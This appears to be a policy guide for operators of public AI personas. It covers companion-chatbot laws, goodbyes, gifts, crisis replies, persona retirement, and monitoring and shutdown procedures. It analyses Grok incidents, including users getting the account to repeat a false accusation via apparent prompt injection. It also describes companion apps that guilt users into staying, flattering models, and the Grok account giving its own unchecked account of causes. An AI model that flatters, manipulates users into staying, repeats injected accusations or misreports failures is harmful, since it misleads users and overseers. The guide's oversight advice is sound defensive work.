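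China's final measures, which five agencies issued in April 2026, are narrower than the December 2025 draft. The draft covered any service that interacts emotionally with humans, as quoted by Jia and Long (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that much would depend on whether this meant only companions or virtually all chatbots. The final measures apply only where the emotional interaction is *continuous*. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's complete translation (2026), they exempt customer service, question answering and work assistants that don't involve such interaction. The legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the key concepts still need better definitions.

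The definition doesn't require the conversation to be private, so it could cover a streamer that comforts its regular viewers every night. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) says the measures are unlikely to reach offshore providers, since the text doesn't mention them.

The measures prohibit excessive flattery that makes users dependent and harms their real relationships. Providers may not make replacing human contact a goal of the service, or offer minors a virtual partner or relative. In the translated text, the two-hour reminder applies to all users, though Latham & Watkins' summary ties it to those who show signs of dependence. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), a trivial amount for a large company, so the power to suspend the service is a more serious threat.

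The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies based on what a system can do, regardless of what its operator intended. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that this could cover ordinary virtual assistants. @grok gives human-like replies and some people return to it, so a lawyer could argue either way about whether the law covers it. The exemption for video game characters won't cover an AI streamer that also talks about its viewers' lives. The law binds whoever makes a "companion chatbot platform" available, which for a character on Twitch might be Twitch, the character's creator or both. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

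In September 2026 California added stricter chatbot rules for minors, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the rules impose time limits and require operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported the rules.

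The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. An operator could therefore avoid regulation by removing the unprompted questions, even if the chatbot remained very affectionate. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires covered systems to notify users that they aren't talking to a human, but this notice needn't appear at the start of an interaction more than once a day.

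Another New York provision, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*, exempts game characters that stay within their fiction and don't "initiate, encourage, or sustain dialogue" about the user's real life. Operators could borrow that phrase as a workable instruction for any comic streamer, whether or not the law covers it.

### Affection, goodbyes and notifications

A performer who tells a crowd "I love you all" is following a convention that everybody understands. "I love you, Daniel", in a private message at midnight, is a claim about a relationship. Harbour Media's Juno can use the first and should never use the second. If Daniel says it first, a cold refusal would be needlessly hurtful, and playing along would mislead him. Juno could answer:

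> That's kind of you, and I'm glad you like the show. I'm an AI, so I can't love you back. Who else was watching tonight?

The last question directs his attention to other fans. Juno also shouldn't claim to be lonely, jealous or waiting for anyone, and it must never suggest meeting. These limits don't apply when Juno performs a song or a play, as long as the audience can tell it's a performance.

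Goodbyes need their own rule because companion apps have handled them badly. An audit summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major apps used manipulative tactics when a user tried to leave. They appealed to guilt, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. In the audit's experiments, these tactics increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because users were curious or annoyed. An operator that judges its persona by conversation length would therefore count the tactics as an improvement.

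China's measures require the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and prohibit it from prolonging the conversation to keep them there. This is a good rule anywhere. When a fan writes "Good night, Juno", the persona should reply "Good night!" without adding a question or sharing news it saved for that moment.

Notifications can do the same thing outside a conversation. In July 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was training customisable chatbots to message people first, within 14 days of a conversation in which the user had sent at least five messages. Meta showed some restraint by limiting the chatbots to one follow-up if the person didn't reply, but Juno should go further and send only what a fan has signed up for, such as "The stream starts at 8". No notification should depend on how long the fan has been away, because the fan would take it to mean that somebody had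 noticed the absence. An earlier version of California's new law had default limits on notifications to children that only a parent could change, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

### Gifts and private messages

On many streams, fans can pay to have a message highlighted. In the Neuro-sama study, fans paid partly to show appreciation and partly to perform briefly with the character, since a paid message can give it a new topic. This is fairly innocent when a student spends five dollars to hear a joke, but the same arrangement also sells attention to people who are desperate for it.

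Each paid answer takes the place of an unpaid one. Suppose Juno can answer 100 messages an hour, and 5,000 viewers each send one. If nobody pays, each viewer has a 2% chance of getting an answer. If 60 viewers buy an answer, the other 4,940 share the remaining 40, and their chance falls to 0.8%. This gives the fans who most want to be noticed a reason to pay, and that reason gets stronger as more viewers pay.

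Juno's operator can reserve most answers for unpaid messages chosen at random. It can also cap each fan's monthly spending, publish no ranking of donors, and refund money that a child has spent. Juno thanks everyone in the same words whatever they gave, and never hints that it needs money. In a private chat, the software could answer everybody, so no shortage of answers justifies a charge. The operator would be withholding affection and then selling it, so Juno shouldn't accept gifts there.

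Harbour should decide separately whether to offer private messages, because they make the persona a companion rather than a performer. No one else is present, the persona is more likely to remember the fan, and all three companion laws are much more likely to apply. The simplest policy is to offer no private messages and direct fans to the public chat. If Harbour does want to offer them, it should restrict them to adults, let fans delete the persona's memory of them, and end each session after a set time, as Microsoft did with Xiaoice. It should also test private messages separately, because a persona that behaves well in public may not behave well in private.

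### When a fan in crisis writes in public

OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Public personas will get fewer such messages, but a large one should expect them regularly. Replying in an open thread can also draw a crowd to someone in crisis, and some of the crowd may be cruel.

California requires covered operators to refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a similar referral and reasonable efforts to detect such messages. China's measures go further by requiring providers to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact when life is at risk. A reply account usually doesn't have those contact details, although the platform may.

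Staff should write Juno's reply beforehand with the help of a crisis organisation, and the software should post it unchanged:

> I'm an AI, so I'm not the right one to help with this, but there are people who can. In Ireland or the UK, you can call Samaritans free on 116 123 at any hour. If you're in immediate danger, call 112 or 999.

The reply doesn't repeat what the fan wrote, so a screenshot of it reveals less. Juno then stops joking in that thread, and a trained staff member takes over and also uses the platform's reporting tool. On a stream, a moderator keeps the message off the screen and contacts the fan directly. Juno shouldn't invite the fan to a private chat with itself, even though that might sound caring, because the fan needs help from a person.

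A fan who writes "I'm dying" may be in danger or may just find something funny. If the software can't distinguish the two, it should still give a helpline number, because an unnecessary one is only a small embarrassment.

### Changing or retiring the persona

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model known for its warmth, from ChatGPT without warning. Some users mourned it as a friend or partner, and many others preferred how it wrote. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days and promised to give notice next time. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but some users protested again.

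Even a small percentage matters here, because the people who still choose an old version are likely to be the most attached to it. With 100 million daily users, 0.1% would be 100,000 people. OpenAI may still have been right to retire GPT-4o, which was known for flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. An operator can't keep a harmful trait forever because people have grown fond of it, but it can avoid making the loss a shock. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that reactions may depend on how a disruption happens as well as on the relationship. Research on fans of human streamers has also found real distress when a favourite retires or takes a long break.

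An operator can't always control when its service closes or changes hands. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million opening bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the service was still running but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) said a court had approved the bidding rules in November. Users could lose their characters or find them under new management. A buyer may also want the private conversations, so an operator should promise from the start not to pass them to anyone else without the fan's consent. It should also set aside enough money to close the service decently.

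For Juno, 60 days' notice of retirement and 30 days' notice of a new voice or personality would be reasonable. A dangerous fault is an exception, and staff then make the change at once and explain it the same day. Harbour stops taking gifts when it announces the end, because a farewell would otherwise be the most profitable week of Juno's life. Juno doesn't plead to be saved or pretend to be afraid. The staff sign the announcement themselves:

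> Juno's last stream will be on 30 April. The show costs more than it earns, and we've decided to end it. We have no reason to think Juno will feel this, but we know that some of you will. We've turned off gifts and will refund unused subscriptions. You can download your messages until 30 June, when we'll delete them. The fan forum will stay open for a year, and two of us will be there every evening this week. — Aoife and Mark, Harbour Media

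## Monitoring the persona, correcting it and taking it offline

Harbour Media can plan Juno's farewell months ahead, but in an emergency it may have to take Juno offline within minutes. Good written rules make an emergency less likely but can't rule it out, because a model follows instructions less reliably than ordinary software follows code. After @grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)).

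### How rare failures become daily ones

Suppose a persona posts a million replies a day, about three times @grok's average in the autumn of 2025. Suppose also that only one reply in 10,000 is a serious failure, such as abuse of a religious group or a false accusation against a named person. That gives

1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 serious failures a day.

Some people in any large audience will also try to make the persona say something shocking, as users did with Tay and Lee Luda. If the persona gets a million requests a day, 1% of them are attempts of this kind, and it resists 99% of those, 100 still succeed every day. People who cause a failure on purpose usually want others to see it, so these failures spread further than accidental ones. They also come in bursts, because people copy a trick that works, so the average failure rate on quiet days is a poor guide to the rate during a burst.

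Testing before launch can't rule out failures this rare unless the test is very large. The operator needs about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000. A few testers will also think of fewer tricks than the public will.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of what went wrong. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, gives the times of the first public statements. Together they produce this timeline, in Pacific time:

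| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 to 6 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly"; xAI adds a published instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | A code update brings a set of old instructions back into use |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the posts and begins to investigate |
| 8 July, about 3 pm | The update has been live for 16 hours when xAI disables replies; the Grok account blames "an earlier model iteration" |
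| 9 July | Musk says Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and blames the old instructions |

In May, xAI had promised that staff would monitor the account around the clock. If they noticed the posts before noon, as "morning" implies, at least three hours passed before they stopped the replies. At the rate researchers measured that autumn, @grok would post about 25,000 replies in three hours in English alone. Most would have been harmless, but xAI couldn't have known which until it found the cause.

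Once xAI acted, it sensibly limited what it took offline. It froze Grok's public account but let people keep using the chatbot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*.

On 11 July xAI gave an unusually detailed explanation, quoting the faulty lines and stating when they went live. But it didn't mention the instruction about politically incorrect claims, which Michigan Public says xAI removed on the day of the posts. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs told lawmakers that the cause was "a bug, plain and simple" and an "unintended update", Jewish Insider reported. That may be true of the old instructions, but xAI had deliberately added the one about politically incorrect claims. The company may have had good evidence that this instruction did no harm, in which case it should have said so in its explanation.

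The consequences were uneven, so an operator can't rely on customers to punish a failure or to forgive one. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland turned to the European Commission over remarks about its politicians, according to the news site Maginative. Members of both US parties wrote to Musk on 11 July (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025)). 404 Media reported that a planned partnership with the US government fell apart. Yet within days of the posts, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025).

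### The sexualised images

By May 2025, users were getting @grok to undress women in photographs. In late December it became a craze to reply to a woman's photo and ask @grok to put her in a bikini. The account would post the altered picture publicly in the same thread. Bloomberg reported a count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January 2026. Some of the images showed children. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

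This happened because the feature did what users asked and xAI had not put adequate limits on it, not because of a faulty update. At the start of January, X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January it restricted @grok's image replies to paying subscribers, but everyone could still make the pictures with X's editing button. On 14 January, about two weeks after the craze took hold and eight months after the first reports, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Journalists could still get such images later that month.

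Musk had meanwhile joined in, asking Grok to put his own head on a bikini picture and calling the result "perfect", as Masnick and Bode recount on the technology site Techdirt. He wronged nobody by doing this to himself, but his example can't have made it easier for an employee to propose switching the feature off.

Governments acted faster than usual. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access within 5 to 22 days. Malaysia and the Philippines did so after the company promised new safeguards. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own later that month and had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. In February, Paris prosecutors searched X's offices. Three teenagers from Tennessee and the city of Baltimore each sued xAI in March. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June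 that Grok had broken the country's privacy law.

### The accusations of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, @grok accused Musk, without basis, of watching child abuse material, and it called for his assassination. Users had written the text and got the account to repeat it, much as Fabian Stelzer had got it to praise Glif a year and a half earlier.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that Grok gave a "prompt-injection glitch" as the cause. *Prompt injection* means planting text that a model will process as an instruction. The explanation is plausible, but it came from the chatbot, and chatbots usually don't have access to their makers' fault records. How long the posts continued and what xAI changed are not public, and no regulator is known to have acted.

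Musk has one of the largest audiences in the world and could easily answer an accusation, but the same fault might have led the persona to repeat one about a teacher or a shopkeeper, who could not. A persona should therefore not repeat an accusation against a named person just because a user supplied the words, even as a quotation or a joke.

### Releasing changes in stages

The operator should treat every edit to the prompt, model, filters or search tool as a new release. Staff use the changed version first. It then writes 1% of public replies for three days, 10% for another day or two, and then all of them. At a million replies a day, the 1% stage produces 30,000 replies. If the change causes one serious failure in 10,000 replies, this stage has a 95% chance of including at least one, though someone still has to notice it. A small release attracts fewer troublemakers than a full one, so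 testers should also attack the new version.

Changes should go live on a working morning, when the people who can undo them are at their desks. The July update instead went live at about 11 pm. An urgent fix can skip the stages if it restores a version that has already run safely, but a newly written instruction should go through them however urgent it seems.

The operator should also keep the test results. Lawmakers asked xAI whether its tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs, and what had happened to the checks it promised in May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025)). A company with good records could answer both questions quickly.

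### Finding the failures

Reading a random sample is a poor way to catch rare failures. If staff read 1,000 of a million replies a day and one reply in 10,000 is a serious failure, they will see one about every ten days. Software has to scan all the replies and pass the suspicious ones to people. Suppose it catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. Staff then get about 1,090 replies a day, 90 of them real failures. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them takes about nine hours, which a team with one reviewer on duty at all times could handle.

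The random sample is still necessary, since it can reveal the kinds of failure the software misses and any slant too mild to trigger an alarm. Staff should also read the day's most-viewed replies, because an ordinary mistake does more harm when more people see it.

They then need a shared scale, so that nobody has to debate at three in the morning how bad something is:

| Level | Example | What staff do | Time limit |
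|---|---|---|---|
| 1: minor | A rude joke, a small factual slip | Correct it in the thread | One day |
| 2: significant | The same wrong or slanted answer in many threads | Restrict the subject and correct every copy | Four hours |
| 3: serious | Abuse of a group, a false accusation against a named person | Stop that type of reply and remove the posts | 15 minutes |
| 4: critical | A sexual image of a child, a credible plan to hurt someone, or level 3 failures spreading across threads | Stop all public replies and alert the authorities where required | 5 minutes |

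The time limits run from the first alarm. At level 4, staff also have to preserve evidence for the police without sharing illegal images among themselves. Masnick and Bode describe a lawsuit alleging that xAI reported a man's abuse images but sent only the original photograph, and didn't respond when police asked for the thousands of images Grok had made from it. No court has ruled on this, but an operator can decide in advance who will answer such a request.

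### Who can stop the persona

Somebody with the power to stop the account has to be on duty at every hour. A week has 168 hours, so filling this role takes at least four full-time people, or five allowing for holidays and illness. Vergnolle notes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents, while an outside estimate gave Grok 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. X had other moderators, but a safety team of that size couldn't have covered nights and weekends on its own.

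The operator should publish the job titles of the people on this rota and give their names to the platform and regulators. The person on duty must be able to stop the persona without anyone's permission, even if the owner wants it to keep running. Nobody should be penalized for stopping it by mistake. A monthly drill will show whether the stop button works and whether the person on duty can find it.

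The system should also pause automatically if the number of flagged replies reaches ten times its normal level within a few minutes. A persona that sends a million replies a day sends nearly 700 a minute, so waiting 15 minutes for someone to decide means another 10,000 replies. Two people should have to agree before the system restarts.

A good objection to an automatic brake is that opponents could set it off deliberately, perhaps to silence a persona the night before an election. The best protection is to make the brake narrow. The operator can build separate switches for images, edits to photos of real people, quotations of users' text, each language and each sensitive subject. If X had used such a switch on 2 January, @grok could have kept answering questions about football. A switch must also close every route to the same output, which X's subscription rule did not do. Charging for a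 harmful feature limits how many people can use it but doesn't make it less harmful.

While Juno is offline, anyone who tags it should get a fixed message, because users will otherwise come up with their own explanation for the silence. The message could be "Juno's replies are off while staff fix a fault. Updates are posted at [link]."

### Reaching the people who saw it

A wrong news claim can usually stay up with a correction beneath it, but abuse, threats and sexual images have to come down. Staff should replace each of these posts with a notice that says what kind of post it was without repeating it. They should also deal with every copy, as they do with news errors, and write privately to anyone the persona named or depicted, offering to help get reposts removed.

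Most people who saw the mistaken post won't return to the thread for a correction. X already notifies users who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later receives a Community Note, and it could do the same when @grok makes a serious error. An operator on someone else's platform can ask for this, but may have to settle for pinning a notice to the persona's profile while screenshots of the post are circulating.

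A public report should follow within a week, with a short notice on the first day. xAI's July statement is a reasonable model for explaining a cause. It would have been more useful if it had also covered:

- how many replies were affected, in which languages, and how many people saw them
- when the first alarm came and who decided to stop the account
- what tests the change had passed, and why they missed the fault
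- which instructions staff removed, including any they now think were harmless
- what has to be true before the persona returns, and who will check

### Who should apologise

On 8 July 2025, the Grok account announced that "we" were removing the antisemitic posts. Sources disagreed about whether the persona or the company was speaking. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) attributed the statement to xAI, while Czopek attributed it to Grok. Willison (2025) credited the longer explanation that followed to @grok, while Maginative wrote that it appeared to come from the company.

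An apology is partly an offer to answer for what happened, but a persona can't lose its job, testify to a committee or promise better filters next week. If it apologizes convincingly, the audience may feel that somebody has taken responsibility when nobody has. Czopek's employer, PolitiFact, asked xAI what it was doing about hate speech and got no reply, though posts from the Grok account told users that xAI had taken action.

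In a smaller fault in August 2026, Grok's website began sending some users paragraphs of gibberish. Сизов (2026) reports in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* that the Grok account on X apologised for what it called a rare temporary failure, but the status page it pointed people to showed no incidents. xAI didn't answer journalists.

There is still a strong case for using the persona's account. Its followers may not know the operator's name, and a statement on a corporate website will miss most of the people who saw the offending post. A correction under the same name and picture is also easier to match with a screenshot. But using the account doesn't require the model to write the text. Staff should write it, label it as theirs and sign it:

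> From the staff of Harbour Media, not generated by AI: Between 09:10 and 09:35 Irish time, Juno posted abuse about Muslims in 38 replies. I approved the change that caused this, and I'm sorry. We've removed the posts and turned off public replies. Our full report will be here by Friday: [link]. — Aoife, standards editor

Juno can correct minor errors in its usual voice, since "I got the date wrong" is clear and doesn't need a signed statement. After a serious failure, Juno should send every question to the staff's page and make no jokes. When users called for "MechaHitler" to return, Grok replied that it was "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". "Exterminated" was an appalling word to use after posts praising Hitler.

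A signature can also be used to find a scapegoat. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI publicly blamed one employee for the February 2025 edit that shielded Musk and Trump. If one employee can change the prompt alone, the people who designed the approval process are also at fault. The person who signs should be senior enough to change that process.

### What regulators, courts and platforms can order

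| Who | What they can do to a persona or its operator | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Delete posts, limit their reach, suspend the account | Minutes to days |
| Governments that block services | Cut off access for a whole country | Days |
| European Commission | Require better handling of risks on very large platforms; fine up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Months to years |
| Ofcom | Require changes; fine up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater | Months to years |
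| Courts | Award damages, order the operator to stop | Days for an urgent order, years for a judgment |

Only the platform can act while a failure is still unfolding, and it can target a single post. Blocking a country's access is quick, but it also removes everything harmless. Regulators are slow, but they can demand changes to the system behind the posts.

The European Commission's powers come from the Digital Services Act, which makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a case about scam advertisements that took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, from April 2024 to December 2026. Meta can now reply before any decision. The Commission also suggested better measures, including training for reviewers and easier reporting,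 which an operator could usefully review before it faces proceedings itself.

An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. X has also begun sending Ofcom quarterly reports on hate and terror content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report showed faster reviews, but Ofcom still had concerns about how well X takes down illegal content. Similar reports on a persona's failures would let a regulator see a trend before it became a scandal.

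### When the operator owns the platform

If an independent company's persona breaks the rules on X, the company answers for the words and X decides whether the account stays. Twitch could ban Neuro-sama because Twitch didn't own the persona. When X suspends @grok, the same business is responsible for the posts and decides the penalty, and it loses traffic by being strict.

Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed under the Digital Services Act mentions Grok. She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and that X should have assessed it either way. That seems right at least for the public reply account, since it posts on X, under X's rules, to X's users. It is less obvious for the separate Grok app. The Commission's decision may settle which parts of Grok X has to assess.

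American law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It is unsettled whether that protection extends to a company whose own model produced the post. Will Stancil, a political commentator, said he was considering a lawsuit after Grok, at another user's request, wrote and published a plan for breaking into his home and assaulting him (TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk After Grok AI Devises Plan*).

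xAI wants users to bear the cost. In July 2026, facing lawsuits over Grok's images, it sued a man accused of making abuse images with Grok, and asked the court to make him pay for the claims his victims had brought against the company. It said it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and made 73,604 reports to the US centre for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests. Those figures suggest real enforcement against users, and the man may well deserve to pay. Masnick and Bode, on a site that has long argued for holding users rather than platforms liable, still find it strange for a company to sue someone for using its tool in a way the tool allowed.

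When a user gets the persona to produce something that harms someone, the user and the operator can both be responsible. The user chose the victim, and the operator decided what the model would produce and whether to publish it without a check. An operator that blames every failure on the user has little reason to fix the tool, and users have little reason to behave if they can blame the tool.

Until courts decide, a company that owns both the persona and the platform can put the division of responsibility in writing. It can name one executive who is responsible for the persona's posts and another, outside the product team, who enforces the platform's rules against it. The second executive should handle complaints about the persona under the same rules and deadlines as complaints about any other account. An outside auditor can then compare how long abusive posts stay up when they come from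 the persona and when they come from other users.
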